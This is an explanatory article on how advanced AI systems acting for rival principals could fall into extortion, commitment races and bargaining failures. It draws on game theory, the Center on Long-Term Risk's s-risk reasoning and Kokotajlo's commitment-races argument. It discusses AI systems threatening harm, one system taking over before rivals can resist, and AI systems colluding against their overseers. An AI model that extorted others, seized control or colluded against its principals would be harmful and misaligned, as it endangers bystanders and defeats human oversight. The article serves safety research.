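# Preventing extortion and commitment races between advanced AI systems

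## What do bargaining failure, extortion and commitment mean?

Extortion and commitment races are two ways AI systems acting for different people or organisations (their principals) could greatly harm one another and bystanders. Principals have conflicting interests, as when two firms want the same contract or two states want the same territory, and advanced AI systems may come to handle such disputes for them. The systems may then threaten one another, or bind themselves early to demands that cannot all be met. Research on preventing this draws mostly on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on political scientists' work on the causes of war.

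The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* is a research agenda for avoiding conflict between AI systems powerful enough to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure: miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, which is unwanted cooperation. The main concern about collusion in AI safety is that AI systems will work together against the interests of the people they serve or the people who oversee them. Hammond and colleagues also point out that aligning each AI system with its own principal, so that it wants what the principal wants, does not prevent conflict if the principals want incompatible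 things.

Some of the people who care most about these failures accept suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering, especially extreme suffering, over creating happiness or other goods. On the strictest view, no amount of happiness could make up for the worst suffering. Milder views only give suffering extra weight, and people who hold them can still care about freedom, knowledge or the survival of humanity.

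An s-risk (short for "suffering risk") is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has occurred on Earth. One example would be a civilisation spread over many planets that kept vast numbers of sentient beings in misery. If everyone died painlessly, most people would call that a catastrophe, but it would not be an s-risk. Threats are relevant to s-risks because a threatener chooses a harm based on how much the target minds it.

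### Offers, warnings, deterrence and extortion

Extortion means demanding something by threatening a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in carrying out. For example, a man extorts a shopkeeper if he threatens to smash her windows unless she pays him $200 a month. Smashing them takes effort and risks arrest, so he would leave them alone if he did not expect the threat to get him money. A window cleaner who proposes to wash the same windows for $20 is making an ordinary offer, because declining leaves her where she was before he came in. If the shopkeeper refuses the extortionist and he breaks the windows because she refused, that is an executed threat.

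Her wholesaler tells her that he will stop deliveries unless she pays her bills. This is a warning, though it can sound like a threat, because he loses money on every unpaid crate and would stop even if he had said nothing. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, treated such statements as only information about the speaker's incentives.

Deterrence, like extortion, can rely on threats that the person making them would rather not carry out. Suppose the shopkeeper puts up a sign promising to take every shoplifter to court, even over a chocolate bar. The lawsuit would cost her far more than the chocolate, so after a theft she would rather let the matter drop. In that respect, her sign works just like the demand for $200. But she is asking people only to refrain from harming her, so a customer who complies gives up nothing he had a claim to, whereas a victim of extortion who complies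 ends up poorer than if the extortionist had never existed.

That test requires a view about who had a claim to what, so it will not settle every case. One of Schelling's examples of a threat that the threatener would rather not carry out is a union's threat to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. Whether the union is extorting the employer or defending itself depends on which wage we treat as the starting point.

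Schelling observed that a person who makes such a threat would at no point gain by carrying it out. He may still gain by committing himself to carry it out, because the target responds to the belief that he will. If the threat works, he never has to carry it out, whereas a window cleaner whose offer is accepted has to wash the windows. So even a threat of enormous harm can require very little of the person making it, provided that the target believes it.

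### Why rational parties fight

A bargaining failure is an outcome of a negotiation that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached. For example, when the threat against the shop is carried out, the owner has broken windows, and the extortionist has no money and may have the police after him. Both would have preferred that he simply go home. War is the case scholars have studied most. The puzzle is why the two sides don't work out who would get what after the war, agree to that division, and avoid the losses from fighting.

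*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates the puzzle with two parties who must divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, party A wins a fight with probability *p*, and fighting costs the parties *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If neither likes gambling for its own sake, both prefer a peaceful settlement to fighting whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, is the total cost of the fight, so there are more settlements that both prefer when the fight would be more destructive.

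An explanation of bargaining failure therefore has to show what keeps the parties from finding a deal within the bargaining range, or from sticking to one. Their opposed interests and the fact that each might gain from winning are not enough to explain it. Fearon considers three possible explanations.

**Bargaining can fail when the parties cannot credibly commit to keeping a deal.** Two gunslingers would both prefer peace to a shootout, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can convince the other that he won't. The same problem can eliminate the bargaining range in the $100 example. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins three times in four. Attacking first is then worth $55 to either party, and $100 is not enough to give both of them $55. Deals that both prefer to fighting still exist, but none would hold because at least one party would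 gain by attacking first. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate the range by themselves. He thinks it more plausible that they narrow it and make other bargaining problems worse. He gives more weight to preventive war, in which a declining power attacks now because its rising rival cannot commit not to exploit its strength later.

**Private information.** If each party is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 satisfies both. Rational parties with the same evidence should not disagree like that, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. Sharing that information is difficult because each gains by looking stronger or more determined than it is, and the other side knows this and discounts whatever it hears. Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while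 the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew its own reformed army better, but the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese announcements about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Sometimes even a party that badly wants to tell the truth cannot convince the other side. In a later edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a prisoner whose captors torture him for secrets he does not know.

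**Indivisible stakes.** Bargaining can fail when the parties cannot divide what they are disputing. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian war, for example, was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon finds this the weakest of his explanations, and he seems right, because parties can compensate the loser with money or concessions elsewhere, or they can draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars among themselves by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. The parties could always toss a coin for the throne, but the loser might then decide to fight anyway.

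### A game of Chicken

Even if both sides know everything relevant and would keep any deal they made, they still have to settle on one of the many deals in the range, and each prefers the one that favors it most. Schelling observed that the range has no natural stopping place. At any point in it, at least one side would have accepted less rather than have no deal, and the other side knows this.

The game of Chicken shows this difficulty in its simplest form. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each must either Dare (drive on) or Swerve. The payoffs below come from *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), which studies changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, however they would have bargained originally. The paper's version also gives one player an option that a rational player would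 never use, which is omitted here. Player 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. Chicken has two pure equilibria, meaning equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, Player 1 Dares and Player 2 Swerves. Player 1 gets 5 and would get 3 by Swerving, while Player 2 gets 1 and would get −9 by Daring. In the other, the roles are reversed. Both Swerving is not an equilibrium, because either player could then go from 3 to 5 by Daring.

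There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player Dares with probability one in six. Against such an opponent, Daring and Swerving both give an average payoff of about 2.7, so neither player has a reason to change. They crash one time in 36. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), used a game of this type to model two countries deciding whether to mobilise troops. It judged the mixed equilibrium more plausible when the players share no principle for choosing between the other two. The Academy also concluded that improving the loser's payoff usually makes war less likely. In the table above, raising the payoff for Swerving against a Daring opponent from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of a crash from 2.8% to about 2.4%.

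The rules of the game give a player no reason to expect one pure equilibrium over the other, and each player prefers a different one. A fair coin toss to decide who Dares would be worth 3 to each on average, but a player who already expects to Dare while the other Swerves is counting on 5 and will turn it down. If both players think that way, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out, no agreement looks good to both of them, and if both then act on what they expect, they crash. Asking the players what they expect doesn't help much either, because each has a reason to claim confidence in the equilibrium it prefers, whether or not that is true, to press the other to Swerve.

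People often reach agreement anyway by settling on an outcome that stands out to both sides, such as a round number, a river as a border, or whatever happened last time. Schelling called these outcomes focal points. They work when each side can guess what will stand out to the other. He warned that such guessing goes badly when the opponent is a completely different kind of person, as when a father tries to guess the lowest ransom a kidnapper would accept. Two AI systems with different designs might have the same trouble.

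### What makes a commitment credible

One player can settle the outcome alone by removing their own option to Swerve. If Player 1 visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, Player 2 gets 1 by Swerving and −9 otherwise, so Player 2 Swerves. Player 1 has made a credible commitment, which means binding one's future action in a way that others have good reason to believe will hold. But if Player 2 has already thrown out their own wheel, neither player can Swerve and they crash. Since each player gains by committing first, both may rush to commit with little thought, which is called a commitment race.

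A commitment can also be conditional, meaning that it depends on what the other party does or has committed to. Suppose Player 1 can see Player 2's choice before acting, and binds itself to Swerve if Player 2 Swerves and to Dare if Player 2 Dares. Player 2 now gets 3 for Swerving and −9 for Daring, so both Swerve. This is deterrence as the Royal Swedish Academy describes it. The retaliation need not be certain, since with these payoffs any chance of it above one in seven makes Daring worse for Player 2 than Swerving.

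Conflict can arise both when agents are unable to commit and when they are able to. The gunslingers fight because they cannot bind themselves to keep a deal, while the two drivers crash because they have bound themselves to incompatible demands. Hammond and colleagues list both problems under commitment, noting that agents who cannot commit miss out on mutual gains, and that agents who can may use the ability for threats and extortion, or bind themselves to a mistake.

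It is hard for people to bind themselves. Schelling imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Saying "that's my final offer" achieves little, as anyone can say it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, and the seller can check this. Even then the commitment can fail, because the seller may offer the third party a small sum to call off the bet, or may have made a similar commitment to $19,000 first.

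An AI system might be better able than the buyer to make its commitments credible, for two reasons. First, others may be able to inspect its code. The buyer needs the bet because nobody can look inside his head. But if a negotiating partner can read a program and verify that it is the one running, the partner can work out what the program will do when someone refuses its demand. The promise is then credible without a reputation or a court to back it. Game theorists study an idealised version of this as a program game, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting.

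The second reason is that an AI system could build a successor to negotiate for it. Schelling noted that a human agent gains bargaining power from instructions that are hard to change and visible to the other side. His example is a buyer whose board of directors has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. An AI system could build such an agent with fixed instructions that the other side may be able to audit. The successor could also be far simpler than the system that built it, which would make it much easier to predict.

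Both routes have weaknesses. Today's most capable systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and outsiders cannot yet use those numbers to predict what a system will do in every situation. A partner also has to know that nobody will replace the program after the inspection. The principal can usually still retrain the system or switch it off. This puts the principal in the same position as the third party who holds the buyer's bet, because the other side can bypass the agent and ask the principal to call off the commitment.

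## Why do people focused on suffering give priority to threats between AI systems?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that works to reduce s-risks, gave its reasons in the preface to its January 2020 agenda. It wrote that s-risks might arise from malevolence, accidents or conflict, and it considered those from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. It worried most about strategic threats against altruistic values, which powerful AI systems or humans with AI assistance might make, and thought such threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. Expected suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future weighted by that future's probability, so a very bad future can contribute a lot even if it is unlikely. CLR pointed to the Cold War as a precedent and thought that advanced AI could make the possible harm much greater.

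The preface spends only a few lines on this. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Several powerful agents with conflicting goals will exist.
2. They will be able to make credible threats.
3. Some of the threats will target what others care about, including the welfare of sentient beings.
4. Some threateners will carry out their threats.

If all four are true, someone will eventually cause suffering on purpose because someone else wanted to prevent it. A person who accepts all four will prioritize threats between AI systems only if they also think that preventing suffering matters a great deal and that executed threats could account for a large share of the suffering we can reduce.

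Several moral views support the first of these further claims. Some give suffering extra or absolute weight. *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes another, the Asymmetry, on which it is bad to create a being whose life contains more suffering than happiness, but at best neutral to create a happy one. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry need not rank suffering above happiness for people who already exist, but will deny that a trillion extra happy beings make up for a billion extra miserable ones. The guide also mentions a more modest view, that we should avoid foreseeable risks of terrible outcomes for beings who get nothing in return, even if we have no settled theory of what makes a population good.

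Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest surplus of happiness over suffering, can reject this priority. If s-risks are improbable and the future will probably be very good, making sure that there is a future may matter more to them. Both sides usually accept longtermism, the view that we ought to focus on the long-term future because most beings will live then and we can predictably help them. Critics of longtermism especially dispute that we can predictably help those beings.

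### Harm chosen for how bad it is

Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, distinguishes suffering that someone intends from suffering that is a by-product of something else. Factory farming is his example of the by-product kind. Farmers don't want the animals to suffer, but cheap meat happens to involve miserable conditions. (He considers factory farming itself several orders of magnitude too small to be an s-risk.) Deliberate harm can come from sadism, hatred of another group, a desire for revenge, or an escalating conflict in which one side threatens a worst-case outcome to make the other yield.

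Threats differ from the other deliberate harms because the threatener need not be cruel. An AI system whose only goal is to gain computing power might run simulations that contain suffering beings, if that helped it predict something. But it would have no reason to make the suffering worse than its work required, and it would switch to a painless method if one took fewer resources. If the same system wanted to extort computing power from someone who cares about suffering, it would look for the outcome this target would give up the most to prevent. The worst suffering it could produce with few resources would be a good candidate.

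DiGiovanni notes that most goals an agent could have are indifferent to suffering, so most failures to give an AI system the right goals would not produce one that wants suffering. Threats are one of the few ways an indifferent system could come to cause suffering deliberately. Accidents, unlike threats, aren't aimed at anything, so there is no reason to expect them to produce the outcomes that people most want to avoid.

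A threatener can't simply name the worst outcome it can imagine, however. An example in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* shows what limits it. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out Bob's savings, though doing so costs her $500. She demands $1,000 for leaving the button alone. Three ratios describe her position:

- If the threat works she gains $1,000, and if she has to carry it out she loses $500, a ratio of 2.
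- Giving in costs Bob $1,000, and refusing would cost him $9,000 more than that if she followed through, a ratio of about 0.11.
- The button does $10,000 of damage to Bob for every $500 it costs Alice, a ratio of 20.

As a rule of thumb, extortion works well only if the first ratio is above 1, the second is below 1 and the third is above 1. If the button also destroyed all of Alice's money, for example, the third ratio would fall to 1 and Bob would have little reason to believe her. Carrying out a larger threat is usually worse for the threatener, which lowers the first ratio, so threateners won't necessarily make their threats as large as they can. They also need to know what the target wants to avoid, so the most effective threat is harder to find if the target successfully hides its values.

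The worry about suffering concerns the third ratio. If making a digital mind suffer takes little computing power, and the target cares about digital minds, the ratio could be far above 20. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer, but threats against humans and animals don't depend on the answer.

### An example with invented numbers

Nobody has good estimates of these risks, so every number here is made up. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone threatens the welfare of sentient beings on an enormous scale. If that happens, suppose there is a 5% chance that the target refuses and the threatener follows through, causing 1,000,000 units of suffering. The expected harm is 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000,000, or 5,000 units.

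By comparison, a side effect of some industry might have a 50% chance of causing 2,000 units of harm, which is an expected harm of 1,000 units. The executed threat is a hundred times less likely but five hundred times as severe, so its expected harm is five times as large.

| | Chance of a threat | Chance of refusal and execution | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 10% | 5% | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
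| Someone certainly makes a threat | 100% | 5% | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |
| Threateners rarely follow through | 10% | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Lower severity | 10% | 5% | 10,000 | 50 |
| Higher severity | 10% | 5% | 100,000,000 | 500,000 |

The result depends mostly on severity. Making the threat certain would multiply the expected harm by only ten, but severity has no upper limit, and people could reasonably disagree about it by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The severity estimate is so high mainly because a threatener chooses the harm for how bad it is. If an executed threat were only as severe as the side effect, its expected harm would be 10 units, a hundredth of the side effect's.

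A critic can instead get a low estimate from the probabilities, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. If threateners follow through only one time in a thousand, the expected harm from threats drops to a tenth of that from the side effect. The factors may also depend on each other. A more severe threat gives the target more reason to give in, so the target might be less likely to refuse it. Halving any of the three factors halves the expected harm, so the one that makes the total large isn't necessarily the one to work on.

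### One powerful system or many

If one AI system takes control of everything before any rival can resist, it has nobody left to threaten, and the first premise fails. In a draft on what they call the polarity problem, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine how likely such a takeover is. In their simplest model, the leading system needs time *A* to prepare an attack. A rival starts later, after a lag *L*, and needs time *D* to prepare a defence. The leader ends up alone whenever *A* is less than *L* + *D*. The formula doesn't include the time the systems take to become powerful, because the model assumes it is the same for all of them.

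The chance that a single AI system becomes dominant depends heavily on how far behind its rival is and how long attack and defence take. If the rival is months behind and attack and defence take days, the chance is at least 92% on the probabilities Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use to illustrate this case. If an attack takes about 30 units of time, the lag is about 15 and a defence takes about 3, the chance is about 0.3%. They argue provisionally that the leader is favoured, partly because attackers seem to have the advantage in cyber conflict when both sides invest little. But more projects competing to build such systems would shorten the lag.

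The objection is serious. The better reply is that threats could come earlier, while several systems or their principals are still competing for control. *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* replies, much more speculatively, that even a system that dominated Earth might one day come into conflict with the systems of other civilisations. It also concedes that there may be no other civilisations, or none that ours could interact with.

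Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think that humanity should prefer to have many systems. If each system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, then a single system that takes over has only that chance of being friendly. Among many systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and humans may be able to join a coalition. But this argument depends on the systems not fighting all the time. In a long war between them, humans could die as bystanders, and a single system might then be the safer risk. Anyone who takes this advice therefore has an extra reason to want research on how to stop the systems fighting.

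### Would anyone threaten the welfare of others?

The possibility of inspecting code gives some support to the second premise, that AI systems could make their threats credible. But a credible threat can still be a bad idea if the target can retaliate. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob also gets a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, and the ratio of her possible gain to her possible loss falls from 2 to 0.4. The same page suggests that retaliation, for example through the courts, may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare today, but it is much less clear who could prosecute a powerful AI system. Bob's button is also a threat, and if it fails to deter Alice, both of them press and the damage is greater than it would be without his button.

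Even if AI systems make credible threats, those threats might be about money. Most people today would dismiss a threat to torture simulated minds but take seriously a threat to their family or career. Even someone who worries about simulated minds probably has a family that could be threatened instead. The extortion we see today fits this. Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "extortion"* reproduces an account by the AI company Anthropic of a criminal who used its coding tool, Claude Code, to steal personal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. He threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes demanding more than $500,000.

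That case involves a human criminal and institutions that fear exposure, so it is weak evidence about bargaining between two AI systems when one of them values the welfare of all sentient beings. Such a target can lose far more than a firm, which can lose only what it has. Threats against unusual values may also be safer to make. If Alice threatens something that many powerful parties value, they may join forces to punish her, but if only Bob cares about the victims, only he has a reason to. So the third premise is most plausible where some powerful systems care about suffering but most don't.

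### Would threateners follow through?

*Research priorities for preventing threats* raises the possibility that sensible agents that can predict each other perfectly would threaten often but almost never follow through. A threatener has nothing to gain from threatening a target that it foresees will refuse, so it only threatens targets that will give in, and then it never has to carry out the threat.

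A comment beneath that page describes a way around the argument. The threatener could choose not to look at how the target makes decisions and commit to threatening regardless. If the target likewise commits to refusing, the threatener carries out the threat. The commenter adds that real AI systems will probably be too complicated for anyone to prove much about their behavior. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argue more generally that even very capable systems might run into bargaining failures. They also argue that a conflict can be terrible for humans even if the systems fighting it lose little.

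Threats could also fail if several extortionists threaten the same target, each with something worse than the last. The target can't satisfy them all, and some may carry out their threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this a threat auction but tentatively concludes that it wouldn't work well, since a target that faces many demands has more reason to adopt a policy of refusing everyone.

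Confident numbers seem least justified for this premise. Whether better reasoning alone would lead AI systems to avoid executed threats is a separate question. But the argument doesn't require threats to be carried out often. With the starting severity above, a threatener who follows through one time in a hundred is enough to match the side effect.

### Larger sources of suffering

Even if all four premises are true, threats could still be a small part of the problem. DiGiovanni lists several ways a civilisation spread across space might cause vast suffering without intending it. It might force digital minds to do its computing, run detailed simulations of evolution, or seed other planets with wildlife that suffers hunger, disease and predation. Threats are also not the only source of deliberate harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Priority areas* includes malevolent people in positions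 of power, who might want others to suffer and could use advanced technology to cause it. *Research priorities for preventing threats* describes threats as one of the most plausible routes to an s-risk, but leaves open whether suffering as a by-product is more serious. Baumann warns that the scenarios described so far may add up to a small fraction of the total, just as medieval scholars could not have foreseen the atomic bomb.

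One reason is that suffering caused as a by-product can go away when a painless alternative becomes easy to adopt. DiGiovanni expects that if digital workers that don't suffer are very easy to design, an s-risk from exploiting digital workers is unlikely by default. A threatener has no such alternative, because the threat works only if the target minds the result. DiGiovanni also argues that a typical future contains less suffering for us to remove than the worst futures could add, which favours working on the worst cases.

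These are reasons to put threats on a short list of priorities, but they don't show that threats should come first. CLR claimed only that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering.

### Why alignment does not remove the problem

As Hammond and colleagues pointed out, even perfectly aligned systems can come into conflict when their principals want incompatible things. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) gives reasons why an aligned system could also get into a conflict that its overseers would not endorse. It might be bad at cooperating, even if it is good at other things. Or it might misunderstand preferences of its overseers that matter for cooperation, such as how unfair a deal they would accept to avoid a fight.

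Aligning an AI system with humane values can even make it a target for threats. If one system cares about all sentient beings and another cares only about computing power, the second can threaten to cause suffering, but the first can't make an equivalent threat because the second doesn't care who suffers. This is why CLR's preface refers to threats against *altruistic* values. That doesn't mean we should build systems without humane values, because a powerful system that didn't care about suffering might cause a great deal of it as a side effect.

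Research on threats could start with the threateners or with their targets. If we know nothing about the agent we can influence, stopping it from making threats is worth as much as protecting it from them. *Symmetry between two types of anti-threat measures* compares this to saving lives in a war. The number of soldiers killed by other soldiers equals the number of such killings that soldiers commit, so if we know nothing about a particular soldier, stopping him from killing another is worth as much as stopping another from killing him. But unaligned AI systems might be more inclined to extort aligned ones, and designers would by definition have less control over what the unaligned systems do. In that case it matters more to prepare the aligned systems, for example by giving them surrogate goals, which are extra goals intended to draw threats away from what matters.

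People with suffering-focused views also disagree about whether alignment research in general reduces suffering. DiGiovanni gives reasons on both sides. An unaligned system might run huge numbers of computations that contain suffering, and it might be especially willing to start conflicts. If alignment research prevented this, people would be better able to think carefully before settling space. But systems with typical human values might spread sentient life widely without doing much about the suffering in it, and a malevolent person could use an obedient system for their own purposes.

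DiGiovanni's other concern is a near miss, in which training almost succeeds at giving a system humane values. Such a system would treat suffering as very important, and a small error could lead it to try to increase suffering. This kind of error has happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but because of a bug it learned to produce as many of them as it could.

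DiGiovanni concludes that alignment research is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks, meaning that one can't count on it to help across the range of plausible assumptions. DiGiovanni considers research on cooperation between AI systems arguably more robust, and possibly easier, because preventing s-risks might require solving only parts of the problem of controlling AI. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that alignment research does harm, but it explains why someone focused on suffering might fund work on threats first, even though alignment is a much larger part of AI safety.

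### Why other longtermists might support this research

Someone who cares about flourishing as much as suffering could accept all the invented numbers above and still fund different work. Suppose AI also has a 10% chance of painlessly killing everyone, and this person values the lost future at 1,000,000 units. The expected loss is 100,000 units, twenty times the 5,000 from executed threats. On the strictest suffering-focused view, the loss is zero because the deaths add no suffering. The person who values flourishing may also think that an AI system indifferent to humans is more likely than an executed threat, and easier to address with technical research.

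People who don't give priority to suffering also have reasons to want research on conflict. A war between AI systems could kill people and destroy resources that everyone wanted. CLR's preface to its research agenda likewise described the questions as worth answering on a range of moral views.

Moral uncertainty is another reason. People disagree about what makes a future good, but almost everyone agrees that extreme suffering is bad. So someone who isn't sure which moral view is right might favour preventing it, even if it isn't the top priority on the view they find most likely. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that moral uncertainty favours preventing extinction instead, because survivors can keep reflecting and correct their mistakes. DiGiovanni replies that survival doesn't guarantee this. AI systems might take control away from humans without killing them, or settlers might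 spread across space before anyone had thought things through, and the distances between them would then make agreement very hard.

People can agree that both risks are bad and still disagree about how to divide the money. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, points out that measures against one risk can increase another, and that resources used for one are unavailable for the rest. DiGiovanni argues on practical grounds that research on AI conflict gets little attention even compared with alignment, so the best opportunities may still be open to the next funders.

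## Why would AI systems rush to make irreversible commitments?

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that a capable AI system could have a strong reason to bind itself early instead of thinking for a long time first, even though a threatener that ends up carrying out its threat would have done better not to make it. His post, on the AI alignment research website Alignment Forum, warned readers that he held its claims weakly. In a September 2020 note, he added that he considered the problem one of the most important things to think about.

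### Bullies and cowards

The argument concerns what Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, agents that choose actions solely by their expected consequences. Such agents don't care how they came to face their options. Suppose a man parks his van across the only exit of a car park and asks for $50 to move it. Many drivers would refuse on principle, because he blocked the exit to get the money. A consequentialist would weigh losing $50 against spending the evening in the car park. The man's motive would matter to it only if paying would encourage him or others to do it again.

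Kokotajlo calls consequentialists cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, and bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. When two consequentialists meet, the one that has already committed does better because the other can only adapt, just as a driver in a game of chicken has to swerve if the oncoming car has no steering wheel. Both can foresee this, so each wants to commit first.

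The same incentive to move quickly applies to defensive commitments. A potential victim can remove a bully's reason to threaten it by visibly binding itself never to give in, but this works only if the victim commits before the bully does.

Reputation usually keeps this in check. Kokotajlo gives the example of a schoolchild who refuses to hand a bully his lunch money because giving in would bring more bullying. He worries about cases where the stakes are so high, or reputation matters so little, that giving in is still the better choice. He also claimed that the first mover's advantage can survive when the same agents interact repeatedly, and cited the folk theorem, a family of results showing that repeated games can have many equilibria. When a reader asked how the theorem showed this, he conceded that it didn't prove anything. He meant only that if both players initially expect player 1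 to punish any departure from player 1's preferred arrangement, player 1 will get that arrangement, and that committing first is one way to create this expectation.

### Why early commitments are ignorant ones

A system that waits before committing can find out how strong its rivals are, what they want and which demands they would fight over. Kokotajlo compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to take the larger part of a pot, which ends the game, or to pass, which makes the pot bigger. Both do well if they keep passing for a long time. But each would rather take the money now than let the other take it on the next turn, and if both reason this way, the first player ends the game at once.

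He argues that AI systems would weigh the value of further thinking against the advantage of committing first, and would therefore commit earlier than is best for everyone. They might then be less wise when they bind themselves than their designers are now, at least in some of the ways that matter. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and fortunately she had no way to make the threat binding.

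Knowledge can even be a disadvantage. Suppose a crude system, without studying its rival, binds itself to fight unless it gets 90% of some resource. If the rival is a consequentialist and clever enough to work out that the crude system has done this, it accepts 10% rather than fight. Kokotajlo made a similar argument to a reader who thought that commitment races were really races in knowledge, which the better predictor would win. He agreed that knowledge matters but denied that more knowledge always means more power.

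### Racing before any contact

In Kokotajlo's argument, "first" and "later" refer to what each agent has learned about the other by the time it decides, not to clock time. For example, two AI systems, A and B, might be in different countries and never have communicated. A studies how B's developers work and predicts that B will look for existing commitments and give way to them, so A commits now. If B has made the same prediction about A, it commits too, and each will think that it moved first.

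An agent could also learn about another by simulating it, running a copy or model of it to see what it decides. This creates pressure to decide quickly. As one reader of the post pointed out, if a rival simulates only the first hundred steps of your reasoning, noticing a mistake on the next step won't affect the rival's decision.

Some researchers think agents could bargain entirely in this way, without ever exchanging a message, which they call acausal trade. Kokotajlo isn't sure that acausal trade is real, but he thinks the pressure would be especially strong there, because agents whose thoughts others can read cannot bluff. He also compares adopting updateless decision theory to making many commitments at once. The theory tells an agent to follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned its own situation.

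The race before contact depends on how well the systems can predict each other. Neural networks are still hard to predict from outside, so a system reasoning about a distant rival could only roughly estimate the probability that the rival had committed, though even a rough estimate can be enough to make committing worthwhile.

### When does it pay to commit first?

Kokotajlo's post contains no calculation. The following one is only an illustration, using Sauerberg and Oesterheld's payoffs for Chicken. A player must decide whether to commit to Dare now, before it can see what the other side has done. Let *q* be the chance that the other side has already committed to Dare.

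If it commits, it crashes and gets −9 when the other side has committed too. Otherwise the other side sees the commitment and Swerves, and the player gets 5. If the player waits, it will see what the other side did. It then gets 1 by Swerving in front of a committed opponent, or 3 when neither has committed and both Swerve. The average payoffs are:

- Committing: −9*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 14*q*
- Waiting: 1*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 2*q*

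Committing is better when 5 − 14*q* is more than 3 − 2*q*, which is true whenever *q* is below 1/6.

| Chance that the other side has committed | Payoff from committing | Payoff from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 5% | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 1 in 6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 50% | −2 | 2 |
| 100% | −9 | 1 |

If both sides commit with probability 1/6, neither can do better by changing its own behaviour, and both commit in 1 case in 36. Each gets about 2.7 on average, but would get 3 if they could agree to wait. Committing and waiting have the same payoffs here as Daring and Swerving in ordinary Chicken, so the chance of a crash is the same as in that game's mixed equilibrium. The race to commit is a game of Chicken played earlier and with less information.

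The one-in-36 figure holds only if both sides are right about *q*. Suppose each thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other has committed. Each expects 4.3 from committing and 2.9 from waiting, so both commit and are certain to crash. An agent that hurries to commit before studying its rival has little basis for estimating *q*.

However, the players become more cautious as crashes get worse. If each of them lost 99 in a crash instead of 9, committing would be worthwhile only when *q* was below 1 in 51, and if both committed with that probability, they would crash about once in 2,600 games. This is somewhat reassuring about wars that would ruin everyone who fights them, but much less so about harm to third parties, because suffering that neither player cares about doesn't make either of them more careful.

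The calculation also leaves out several things that matter in real bargaining. A negotiator can choose how much to demand, and a moderate demand is less likely to clash with the other side's. A player who waits may also discover a better deal. Some attempts to commit will fail. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, *q* could not be higher than 10%, so both sides would always try, but they would crash only once in a hundred games.

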